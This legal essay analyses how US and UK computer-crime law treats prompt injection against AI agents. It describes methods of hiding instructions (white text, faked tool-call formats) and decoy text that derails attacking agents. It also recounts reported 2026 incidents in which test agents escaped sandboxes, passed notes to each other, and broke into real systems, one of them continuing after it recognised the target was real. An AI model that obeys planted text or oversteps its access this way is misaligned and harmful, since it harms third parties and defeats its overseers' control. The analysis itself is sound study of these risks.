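Suppose A instead leaves his text on a public web page, instructing any AI agent that reads it to collect whatever passwords it can find and send them to him. A has never heard of D, and his lawyer argues that nobody can intend to enter a computer without knowing it exists.

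The wording of the CFAA is against an attacker who didn't know which computer the agent would break into. It prohibits accessing "a computer" without authorization and doesn't require the offender to know which one. British law expressly rules out such a requirement. Criminal law takes the same approach elsewhere. A person who leaves a bomb in a railway station intends to kill, even though he doesn't know who will be there.

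Prosecutors have long charged people who release malware without choosing individual victims. They charged Robert Morris, although he didn't pick the machines his worm entered. More recently, the Department of Justice charged a China-based hacker named Guan over malware used against some 81,000 firewalls (devices that filter network traffic) around the world. The victims were whoever owned a firewall of that make with the flaw the attack exploited.

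Malicious code hidden in open-source software is an even closer parallel, because victims download it themselves, much as an agent fetches a web page. In August 2026, Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, a group accused of planting such code. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, the charges against one of them include supplying data for use in computer offences. Such a charge concerns what the defendant distributed, so it would be well suited to a case about instructions planted on a web page.

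A trap for agents is less predictable than malware. Many of the agents that read A's page will ignore the text, and others will have no passwords to send. A can still intend a result that is unlikely, but the low odds make it easier for him to argue that he wasn't serious. If no agent obeys, the prosecutor can charge only an attempt, which generally requires purpose, so A's knowledge that some agent might misbehave wouldn't be enough.

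A might also say that he did not know what his unidentified victims allowed. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, in the Justice Manual, prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. A knew that he had asked nobody for permission, which is the relevant fact here.

Intent to damage unknown victims' systems depends more on what the text asks for. Anyone who writes a command to delete backups, like those Khanna lists, intends damage to whichever system runs it. If A asks only for passwords and an agent accidentally crashes its owner's server while looking for them, he is in much the same position as Morris, who wanted access and caused damage by miscalculation. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) wouldn't apply. The two neighbouring offences might apply if a court accepts that A intentionally accessed the server without authorization.

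### Wording, concealment and the receiving server

Investigators will usually have the planted text, and its wording can be good evidence of intent. Kilovaty gives the example of an adversarial suffix, a string of letters and symbols added to a request to get past a model's restrictions. The string has no ordinary meaning, so it is hard to explain except as an attempt to manipulate the model. Text that copies the internal message format of one company's agent is also hard to explain innocently, and it suggests which product the writer had in mind. Text that names S's ordering system identifies the victim as well.

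Concealment is more ambiguous. It shows that the writer meant the text for software and didn't want people to notice it, but people hide text for different reasons. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a harmless test that used the same trick as A's email. For eleven days in April 2026, pages on Monperrus's own website contained one of three instructions in tiny white type. One imitated the formats that several AI products use for tool calls, another was in plain English, and the third looked like a system reminder. Each was an instruction to contact a logging address and give the agent's name. Monperrus counted a case as fully confirmed only if the request to that address included both the agent's name and the number of the instruction it had read.

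Monperrus looks rather like A in his wording and use of white type, but he differs in what he asked for and what he set up his server to receive. His log collected an instruction number and a name. If A's server has a folder ready for stolen files, or a program waiting for D's server to connect, a jury can infer what he hoped to get. The server's address can also be evidence of intent. Guan and his co-conspirators allegedly registered sophosfirewallupdate.com, which looked as if it belonged to Sophos, the firewalls' maker. What the defendant does next may be the most persuasive evidence, since someone who receives a password and logs in with it can hardly say that he was only curious whether the agent would send it.

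### Court filings and CVs

Some people plant text to get a favourable reading from an AI model, not to break into a computer. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided on 6 August 2026, a man suing without a lawyer had hidden instructions in his court filings. The Connecticut judge had noticed unusual white space in two of them, 404 Media reports. In the hidden text, he instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to work towards reversing a clerk's ruling against him. After the court ordered him to explain himself, he hid more text in later filings, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing.

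Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems because some of his motions had come back with only the word "DENIED", and that the later messages were a joke. The judge didn't believe him. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) recounts the judge's reasoning that Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI in visible text, and that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose. The judge held that "the wrong lies in the attempt", even though the text affected no ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings.

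Elliott's claim that he was running an audit also doesn't fit well with what he wrote. A harmless marker, like Monperrus's logging address, would have been enough to find out whether software was reading his filings, but he asked for a result in his own favour. By calling it an audit, he also admitted that he had placed the text deliberately to see whether software would respond to it, which is part of what a prosecutor would have to prove against A.

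The judge relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power over its own proceedings, and imposed a mild penalty. Elliott must now file on paper at the clerk's office, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. A Brazilian court had earlier fined two lawyers who hid an instruction telling the court's AI systems not to challenge their petition, according to *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) by the law firm Mintz.

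A hacking charge would have been weak in either case. The filers were entitled to submit documents, they sought no information from the court's computers, and a biased summary of one document is a poor example of damage. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, discusses the risk that a job applicant will hide an instruction in a CV to rank it first. A hacking charge would be weak there too, because the applicant wants to mislead an employer, which is closer to fraud than to a break-in. If the CV instead told the recruiter's agent to send back the other candidates' files, the applicant would have the same intent as A.

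### The joke that an agent takes literally

Suppose someone writes in a visible post on a public forum that any AI reading the thread should wipe its owner's disk, and a coding agent does it. If the author wanted only to amuse human readers, he intended neither access nor damage. He may have been reckless if he knew that agents read the forum and sometimes obey what they find. But the CFAA's offence of reckless damage also requires intentional access without authorization, so he has probably committed no offence under the statute. The disk's owner might still sue him for negligence.

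An attacker who plants instructions hoping that an agent will wipe a disk, because he would find that funny, intends the damage, and amusement is only his motive. If he claims the text was a joke for human readers, its visibility is useful evidence, because text that no human can see is unlikely to have been written for them.

### Security researchers

A researcher who tests someone else's live agent can be in a worse position than the joker. Suppose R, an AI security researcher, emails D a hidden instruction for D's agent to visit a page on R's server. R wants the agent to obey and has no permission from D. Albert and colleagues argue that good faith is no defence for someone who intentionally accesses a system without authorization, and that only the owner's consent removes the risk. R could still argue that a single visit to a web page doesn't enter D's computers or cause damage.

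In practice, researchers rely on prosecutors' restraint. Under Justice Department policy since May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The researcher must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to anyone. The results must be used mainly to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. When the department announced the policy, it warned that calling something research is "not a free pass", and gave the example of people who look for flaws in order to extort a product's owners.

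R's test should qualify if R reports the result to D or V. The test would be harder to defend if R asked the agent to send a real customer record as proof. Planting text on a public page requires more care than sending an email, because the researcher can't know whose agent will follow the text or what that agent controls. Monperrus's request for a name and a number was sensible for that reason.

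The policy gives R limited protection. R could not enforce it in court, and Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change it at any time. It covers only federal prosecutions under the CFAA, so a state or foreign prosecutor could still bring a case. It also has no effect on civil claims, as Mondaq notes, and D could easily spend $5,000 finding out that R's test was harmless. Companies sometimes describe unwelcome prompts as hacking. In a 2024 court filing, OpenAI said that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" while gathering evidence for its copyright lawsuit.

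The same policy gives prosecutors some help against A. They can prove that a defendant knew he lacked permission by pointing to technology meant to keep him out, even if it didn't work. If a vendor trained its model to ignore strangers' instructions, that training might count as such technology. Prosecutors may also give weight to the use of a "novel or sophisticated technique" when deciding whether to bring a case.

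### Planted text as a defence

In *Context Bombs* (2026), the security company Tracebit, which sells decoys for catching intruders, describes using planted text to stop AI agents that attack a system. The system's owner puts a short string in a decoy password. The string mentions a subject that the attacker's model refuses to deal with, such as dangerous biology or, for Chinese models, sensitive Chinese politics. When the agent reads it, the model or its provider refuses to continue. Across 152 test runs with five models, the share of attacks that gained full administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) points out that this works only against agents whose models have such restrictions.

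Tracebit's second set of tests, in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), used nine kinds of deception to waste an attacker's time and money or steer its agent away from real targets. One was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Four of the seven models reached an objective in 39 of 40 ordinary runs, but in only 2 of 40 with the report in place.

Like A, the owner in these tests intends to plant the text and intends somebody else's agent to act on it. He also wants to stop the agent from working, which an attacker's lawyer could call an intentional impairment of a system's availability. The CFAA has no exception for self-defence. But a model that refuses a request because of its own safety rules is working as its developer designed it, and remains available for other tasks. An agent that relies on a false report in a system it has broken into isn't damaged either.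 An attacker who sued would also have to explain why his agent was in the owner's system.

Where the owner puts the text is important evidence of his intent. Few people have a legitimate reason to open a decoy password, so nearly everyone affected will be an intruder. Tracebit accepts, though, that an owner's own agents might occasionally read one. A shop that put the same string on its public product pages would also stop its customers' agents, and couldn't claim to be aiming only at intruders.

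Text that extracts information is riskier. One of Tracebit's nine techniques tries to get the attacking agent to reveal its access and intentions. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested going further, with text that makes the agent email the FBI everything it can find about its operators. An owner who planted such text would intend to take data from someone else's computer, as A did, and would be relying on prosecutors to treat the two cases differently.

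### Is planted text protected speech?

A's last argument is free speech, which the MIT students' lawyers also raised in MBTA v. Anderson. American courts treat even source code as speech, but they allow more regulation of code than of ordinary writing because code also makes machines do things. Albert and colleagues expect a court to apply at least intermediate scrutiny to a charge based on a prompt. Under that test, the government must show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

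Corley's distinction between mechanical instructions and advice comes from an earlier Second Circuit decision, Vartuli, and it works against A. The defendants in Vartuli sold software that gave trading signals, and they told customers to follow the signals with "no second-guessing". The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the signals when customers used them that way, even though they were expressed in words. Courts also don't protect words that are the means of committing a crime, such as a forged invoice.

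The argument is much stronger for people who plant text to express something. *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions* (2025) proposes that people add instructions to their own pictures so that AI tools describe them correctly, and tests whether the tools then keep the owner's gender and disability in the description. These instructions are addressed to software but meant to tell human readers who the person is. A law against all planted text would prohibit them, but the CFAA need not, as long as courts require proof that the author intended an unauthorized entry or damage.

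## What users, deployers and developers must have known to commit a crime

The employee who asked D's agent to summarise the morning's mail has the simplest defence of anyone in the example. Section 1030(a)(2) covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission. She intended only for the agent to read some email, and did not know it would log in to S's ordering system. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella, believing it is their own, is not guilty of theft for the same reason.

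Even if she had taken a course on AI security the week before and remembered that agents sometimes obey text hidden in emails, she would know only that hijackings happen, not that one was happening that morning. The same distinction protects D, V and M. V's engineers may have tested their product and found that it follows planted instructions once in a hundred attempts. They still wouldn't know of any entry into S's system, and the test result wouldn't show that they wanted one. Similarly, a telephone company knows that swindlers use its lines every day, but nobody thinks it intends the frauds.

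The employee's position changes if she sees the agent open S's customer records, realises that nobody at D asked for them, and lets it continue because she wants to read them herself. From then on she wants the entry, and her ignorance at the start no longer helps her.

The Justice Manual requires that the defendant knew, at the time of the entry, the facts that made it unauthorized. If D reads its logs on Friday and finds that the agent copied S's records on Monday, what D learned on Friday can't make Monday's entry a crime. Prosecutors can prove what the defendant knew with, for example, a letter telling the defendant to stay out, or the defendant's own words and behaviour. For a charge of access "without authorization", the defendant must also have had no permission to enter the computer under any circumstances.

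### Deliberate ignorance

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) warns businesses about wilful blindness, a doctrine under which a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact may count as knowing it. The firm cites Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case in which a maker of deep fryers copied a rival's design and did not tell the lawyer it hired to check for patents. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that the fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

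A manager at D who strongly suspects that the agent is copying S's records, and orders staff to delete its logs unread, would probably meet both requirements. A manager who merely neglects to read the logs would not, because neglect isn't a deliberate step. Under the CFAA, the doctrine can substitute for knowledge, such as knowledge that S had forbidden the entry, but the prosecutor must still show that the defendant meant to enter.

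Alston & Bird thinks courts may find it harder to decide cases in which a user gives a capable agent a vague goal and the agent breaks into a computer while pursuing it. A court might then consider whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to satisfy the statute's state-of-mind requirements. That would be a major departure, because foreseeability is normally a test for negligence.

### Reckless damage

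In the official text of the CFAA from GovInfo, the word "recklessly" in section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage, and the entry must still be intentional. Lawyers have pointed to this provision since AI companies' own agents began breaking into other people's systems.

Suppose a hacker logs in to a hospital's server with a stolen password and runs a scanning program that he knows might crash it. If the server goes down, he is guilty of this offence, because he meant to enter the server and ignored the risk of a crash, even though he didn't want one. Suppose instead that one of the hospital's suppliers runs the same program on its own network, and the program reaches the hospital's server through a connection that the supplier should have closed. The supplier may have been just as reckless about crashes, but it hasn't committed this offence because it never meant to enter the hospital's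 server.

A first offence carries up to five years in prison if it causes at least $5,000 of loss or another listed harm, such as damage to ten or more computers within a year. Otherwise the maximum is one year.

In addition, this offence and the one in section 1030(a)(5)(C) apply only to access "without authorization", whereas section 1030(a)(2) also covers a person who exceeds authorized access. S had given D a login. If the agent used it to reach records closed to D, D at most exceeded its authorized access and would have committed neither damage offence, however reckless D was.

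In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that the provision could reach a company that switches off a model's safeguards, sets it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to outside networks. That conduct is plausibly reckless, but it doesn't establish the intentional access that the provision also requires. They rely on Morris, the case about the worm, and Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), in which the court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent when the carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system. But Porsche meant to send its update to the car, and Morris meant his worm to get into other people's machines, even though neither planned the harm.

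### How a company comes to know something

The CFAA's definition of a person includes firms and corporations, so a company can commit these offences. A company has no mind of its own, so American courts attribute to it the state of mind of its employees, including junior ones. In New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909), the Supreme Court accepted that a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and for the company's benefit.

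It is harder to decide what a company knew when several employees each knew only part of the facts. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, so that the bank could not avoid liability by dividing up the work. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind to find that a company had an intention that no single employee had.

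The rule makes a company liable for an offence that a human being has committed, so it doesn't cover an AI agent, even one that does work an employee used to do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* makes the equivalent point about civil law, where an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee has committed a tort. Software has no legal duties at present, so it commits no torts or crimes for which a company could be liable. The CFAA's definition of a person ends with any "legal or other entity", which sounds broad, but it doesn't mention software, and the Ninth Circuit has called an AI agent a tool.

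Suppose S emails D to warn that somebody is misusing D's login. The agent that reads D's mailbox leaves the warning out of the morning summary, and no employee sees it. D may have received notice for some civil purposes, but a prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would have difficulty, because nobody at D knew of the misuse.

### Break-ins that no outsider prompted

The break-ins of 2026 by agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic show how these rules apply when there is no hijacker.

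OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that program, then looked for the answers to the exercises.

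Some of the exercises may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in notes they left for one another in Artifactory. The report's detailed chronology is the best evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
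| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert led responders to the ExploitGym test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found that someone had taken it over, shut it down and began closing the known routes |
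| 7–8 July | Got out again by a new route | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Ran code in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July |

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. This suggests that the people handling the matter did not know their agents were responsible. The June alert is worse for OpenAI, because responders had by then traced the activity to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a way into the network. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response, who could have acted on this information, did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

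Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs found six in which a model entered the systems of real organisations, three in total. The exercises required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic says that neither company knew this.

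In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually identified the system as real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. A third, experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

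A human tester who recognized the situation and carried on, as Opus 4.7 did, would have had the necessary intent from that moment. Anthropic did not have that intent because, by its account, no employee knew of the entries until the review in July. Its case is also easier to defend than OpenAI's, because Anthropic was mistaken about internet access, whereas some OpenAI staff had seen agents get out.

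### Would it be a confession?

The breach dominated a Senate hearing on 30 September. An advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before under California's computer-access law, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", as quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

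Ohm is right that someone who found other people's passwords, used them to enter Hugging Face and took private code would expect to be prosecuted. But replacing the AI agent with an employee also adds the state of mind that the prosecution lacks. An employee would have known whose passwords they were and meant to use them, and the law would have attributed that knowledge and intent to OpenAI. His comparison is a good argument that Hugging Face suffered the same wrong as any other hacking victim, but it doesn't identify anyone who meant to break in.

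Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents can show that a company acted knowingly. Only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might behave this way. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju told Johnson, another break-in is at least a knowing one.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has had repeated incidents. It has since admitted that its agents broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal, according to Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. A senator's letter to the company, reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), cites a staff member who told Time magazine that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". California sued in November, and YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that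 OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July breach. For a criminal case, when employees found out matters more than the number of incidents, because OpenAI could not have known in July about a break-in it discovered in September.

Kajunju's argument is most persuasive for a company that runs agents in very large numbers. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. A company that repeated the whole programme unchanged should expect about six more, with roughly a one in 400 chance of having none. This treats the runs as independent, which isn't quite true, since four of the six came from one exercise. At those odds, having at least one more is close to the practical certainty that lawyers call knowledge, even though nobody could say which run would go wrong or whose computer the agent would enter.

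Courts are reluctant to base criminal guilt on statistical knowledge of this kind. A company that digs a long tunnel may be almost sure that somebody will die during the work, but it isn't guilty of murder when somebody does. The companies also changed their testing after they discovered the break-ins. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of internet access, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym.

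OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. Two days earlier, it had learned that agents had taken over one of its own systems. It had closed the routes it knew about, but resuming the tests gave the agents another chance to find others. This is fairly good evidence of recklessness about a further escape, but much weaker evidence that anyone intended or expected the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. In May, agents had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials that they had found on the internet. The prosecution's case would be stronger if an employee had seen this.

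Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. His view helps predict how prosecutors might act, because they must consult that section before bringing a CFAA case. He also doubts that amending the statute would help, since such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

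Other former officials disagree about how much room prosecutors have. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj says that even if an agent does something intentionally, it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime unit for federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly and caused substantial damage. Bailey and Raj have the better argument on the CFAA's wording. As Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

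### When somebody did plant the instructions

A hostile outsider has the intent that is missing in the test cases, so prosecutors don't need to find it in D, V or M.

D, V and M's own conduct also looks more innocent than that of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to break into something, without all the usual safeguards, and the models went after the wrong targets. D wanted a summary of its mail, and V and M supplied a product for office work, presumably with its safeguards on. They may have done too little about a well-known danger, but the danger is that someone else will commit a crime.

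A's involvement creates an added risk for D's staff, because A is guilty of an offence and anyone who knowingly helps him can be guilty as an accomplice. If a manager recognises that A's email contains planted instructions and moves it to the top of the mailbox because A has promised a share of the proceeds, that manager is aiding the break-in. A manager who merely fails to stop the break-in is not an accomplice, because an accomplice has to want the offence to succeed.

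President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 also instructs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of the CFAA and the statutes on identity fraud and wire fraud (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It targets people who use AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", or who use it during such access to further another crime. This specifically includes using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The wording seems broad enough to cover A, even though he used D's agent rather than his own.

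The order concerns access that is already illegal. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to take first, but only Congress can change what they have to prove. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they read it as part of a change that may expose companies to criminal and civil liability that "did not exist just a few months ago". The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create such models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said more generally that the department will investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

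### D finds out and changes nothing

D's position is hardest to defend when it can no longer claim that the attack was unexpected. Suppose A's email makes the agent copy S's customer records on Monday. On Tuesday an engineer at D reads the log, works out what happened and tells the operations manager. The agent is placing several hundred orders a day, so the manager decides to leave it unchanged until the end of the month. On Thursday A sends another email, and the agent copies the records again and deletes some of them.

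Monday's copying is not D's crime, because nobody at D knew about it. By Thursday the manager knew of a serious risk and ignored it without a good reason, which is recklessness. D is responsible for that decision because the manager made it as part of the job and for D's benefit. But recklessness isn't enough for section 1030(a)(2), which requires intent, and the manager wanted the agent to place orders and hoped that A wouldn't write again.

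The deletion is clearly damage, but the manager did not commit the offence in section 1030(a)(5)(B) because the manager didn't intend the entry into S's customer records. D's login is another obstacle to liability, since the offence doesn't cover a person who only exceeds authorized access.

D's position would be much worse if A's first email were still in the mailbox and the agent went through the whole mailbox every morning. Suppose the log shows that the agent copied S's records on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The manager now knows that it will almost certainly do so again on Thursday, and leaves it running. A court could well treat this knowledge of a particular entry into a particular system as intent. D might then be guilty under section 1030(a)(2), provided that D's login did not give access to the records. If the manager had told the engineer on Tuesday to stop reading the logs,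 wilful blindness could take the place of actual knowledge.

D's position also changes if S discovers the copying and writes to the manager on Wednesday to withdraw D's permission to use the ordering system. Under the Justice Manual, the department treats people as unauthorized once they have received and understood an unambiguous notice of this kind. If the manager lets the agent keep placing orders, D intends those entries, and they are now unauthorized. The prosecutor no longer has to prove that anyone at D intended the copying. If the agent deletes S's records during one of those sessions, D has arguably met both requirements of section 1030(a)(5)(B), an intentional unauthorized entry and reckless damage.

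D could reply that the deletion resulted from A's email and not from D's entry, although the agent could not have deleted anything if D had stayed out. If S's letter had banned only the AI agent and still allowed D's human buyers to log in, D could also argue that S had restricted the way D could enter but had not barred D from entering. The Ninth Circuit left that question open in the Comet case.

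The manager's own records could decide the matter. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision about an agent's safeguards, because a written risk assessment can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. This is sensible advice for a company that takes the assessment seriously, but if the manager has written that the agent is copying S's records and that the month's orders come first, that note will be the prosecutor's best evidence.

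## British, European and treaty law on computer misuse

Under the CFAA, A can point out that his computer never connected to S's ordering system and that the agent had a valid login. Neither point helps him much in Britain. The main British hacking statute, the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, begins with an offence of unauthorized access that has three elements:

1. the defendant causes a computer to perform any function;
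2. he does so with intent to secure access to a program or data held in any computer; and
3. the access he intends is unauthorized, and he knows it.

A prosecutor therefore doesn't need to show that A got into any computer. D's mail server performs a function when it stores A's email, and the computer running the agent performs another when the agent opens the email. On a literal reading, even A's own computer would count, because it performs a function when he presses "send".

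A completes the offence even if D's agent ignores the hidden text, because he has still made a computer do something while intending to get D's files. In the United States he would face only a charge of attempt, because § 2(b) requires the underlying offence to have happened.

Under section 17 of the Act, a person secures access to a program or data if, by causing a computer to perform a function, they alter, erase, copy, move, use or output it. Running a program counts as using it, so section 1 covers the installation of A's code on D's server as well as the two thefts of data. The equivalent American offence, section 1030(a)(2), doesn't cover the installation by itself because A obtains no information from it.

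The maximum sentence under section 1 is two years. It rises to five under section 2 if the offender intended to commit a further serious offence, such as fraud. English fraud law avoids the question American prosecutors face with wire fraud of whether anyone can deceive a machine, because under the Fraud Act 2006 a false statement counts even if the defendant submits it to a system that responds without human involvement. A would still have to make a false statement, not merely give an order.

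### Whose consent counts

Khanna's gap argument, that the attack succeeds without anyone exceeding their authorized access, is difficult to make under the British definition of authorization. Under section 17(5), access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and lacks consent "to access by him of the kind in question" from someone who is entitled to control it. The words "by him" mean that the consent must cover access by that person. D agreed that its agent could read the file store, but never agreed that A could. Consent for the customer records has to come from S, which does not know of A.

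DPP v Bignell (1997) was an English case much like that of the American police sergeant. Two police officers had obtained details of cars from the national police computer for private reasons, and the High Court held that they had not committed the section 1 offence. Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected much of the High Court's reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who had permission to view some customers' accounts but looked at others. The Lords held that consent to see one set of data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind.

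Lord Hobhouse suggested that the result in Bignell might still have been right, because the officers had only asked a computer operator to run the search, and the operator had permission to do so. A's lawyer could try to make the same argument, since A also got his data by asking something that had permission to fetch it. But the operator's job was to answer requests from police officers, and nobody had given D's agent the job of answering requests from A.

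Section 1 also doesn't require A to have had a particular computer in mind. If he asks in his email for every customer list the agent can reach, he needn't have heard of S. If he asked only for D's files and the agent copied S's records without being asked to, he has committed the offence by trying to get D's files, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that he intended to take anything from S.

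### A mail server's implied consent

Section 3 covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorized act in relation to a computer and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will impair it. Hindering access to data or making the data less reliable also counts, even if the effect is temporary. The maximum sentence is ten years. Since the act itself must be unauthorized, A might argue that sending email to a company that accepts it from anyone is authorized.

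The leading case on that point is the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon was 16 when the insurance company Domestic and General dismissed him after three months' work. In January 2004 he set a program called Avalanche to send the company emails until somebody stopped it. Most of the emails appeared to come from Betty Rhodes, the human resources manager, and each was copied to other employees. The judgment refers to half a million emails sent and about 5 million arriving at the company's servers.

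Lennon's lawyer argued that the servers existed to receive email, so the company had consented to each message and therefore to all of them. The district judge accepted this and dismissed the charge, but the High Court reversed the decision. Mr Justice Jack agreed that the owner of a mail server ordinarily consents to receiving email, as a householder consents to visitors walking up the path to the door. But the householder doesn't consent to a burglar using the path, or to somebody choking the letter box with rubbish, and the server owner's implied consent doesn't cover emails sent to interrupt the system rather than to communicate with its owner.

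Jack proposed a practical test: imagine that Lennon had asked first. If he had phoned Rhodes for permission to email her about his dismissal, she would have wondered why he bothered, but he would have got a different answer if he had asked to send half a million emails. The court thought the test could also help establish what Lennon knew, and sent the case back for the district judge to decide that. Lennon was eventually sentenced to a curfew (Pinsent Masons, *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*).

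The same test applies well to A. D would have let him send an email about a business matter, but not one with hidden text that makes D's agent install his program. This reasoning applies even though A sent only one email, because Jack relied on Lennon's purpose, which was the same from the first message. In Van Buren, by contrast, the Supreme Court made the sergeant's purpose irrelevant.

The reasoning of the other judge, Lord Justice Keene, helps A slightly more. He distinguished emails that the recipient merely doesn't want from bulk emails that overwhelm the server, and thought that an owner who hasn't blocked the first kind might be taken to accept them. A's single message doesn't overwhelm the server, but Keene was describing unwanted emails that do the server no harm, and an email that leads to the installation of a stranger's program isn't harmless. If the hidden text asks only for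 files, his distinction helps A more, but a prosecutor would then rely on section 1, which depends on whether D consented to A having the files.

A would be in a worse position if he had posed as somebody at D. The court held that Domestic and General had not agreed to receive malicious emails sent in its own manager's name. Jack left open whether a harmless joke sent under a false name might be different.

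*Lennon* interpreted an earlier version of section 3, which prohibited unauthorized "modification" of a computer's contents. Parliament has since replaced this with the wider term "unauthorised act", but authorization still depends on consent from the person responsible for the computer, so the reasoning should carry over. *Lennon* is less helpful when A leaves his text on a web page and D's agent fetches it, because A then sends D nothing. The prosecutor can rely instead on section 3(5), under which doing an act includes causing it to be done. The unauthorized act would be the agent's installation of the code, and under section 17(8) its authorization depends on whether the person who caused it had consent.

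### Recklessness and ready-made attacks

The American offence of reckless damage requires intentional, unauthorized access to a computer in addition to recklessness. Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act instead requires only an act that the defendant knows is unauthorized. Suppose A plants text on a web page telling agents to collect passwords, knowing that some of them may crash their owners' servers while searching. American prosecutors would have to prove that A intentionally accessed a server that crashed. In Britain, A's awareness of the risk could be enough if it was unreasonable to take it.

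The manager at D who knew about the copying and did nothing also faces a greater risk of prosecution in Britain. If A's first email is still in the mailbox, the manager knows that the agent will open S's customer records again the next morning and that S hasn't agreed to this. A prosecutor could argue that by leaving the agent running, the manager causes an act he knows is unauthorized. If he also sees a danger that the agent will delete records, he may be guilty of the section 3 offence. D's login is an obstacle to the American charge of reckless damage, but it would not protect him under section 3. The employee who asked for a summary of her mail still commits no offence, because she didn't know that the agent was doing anything unauthorized.

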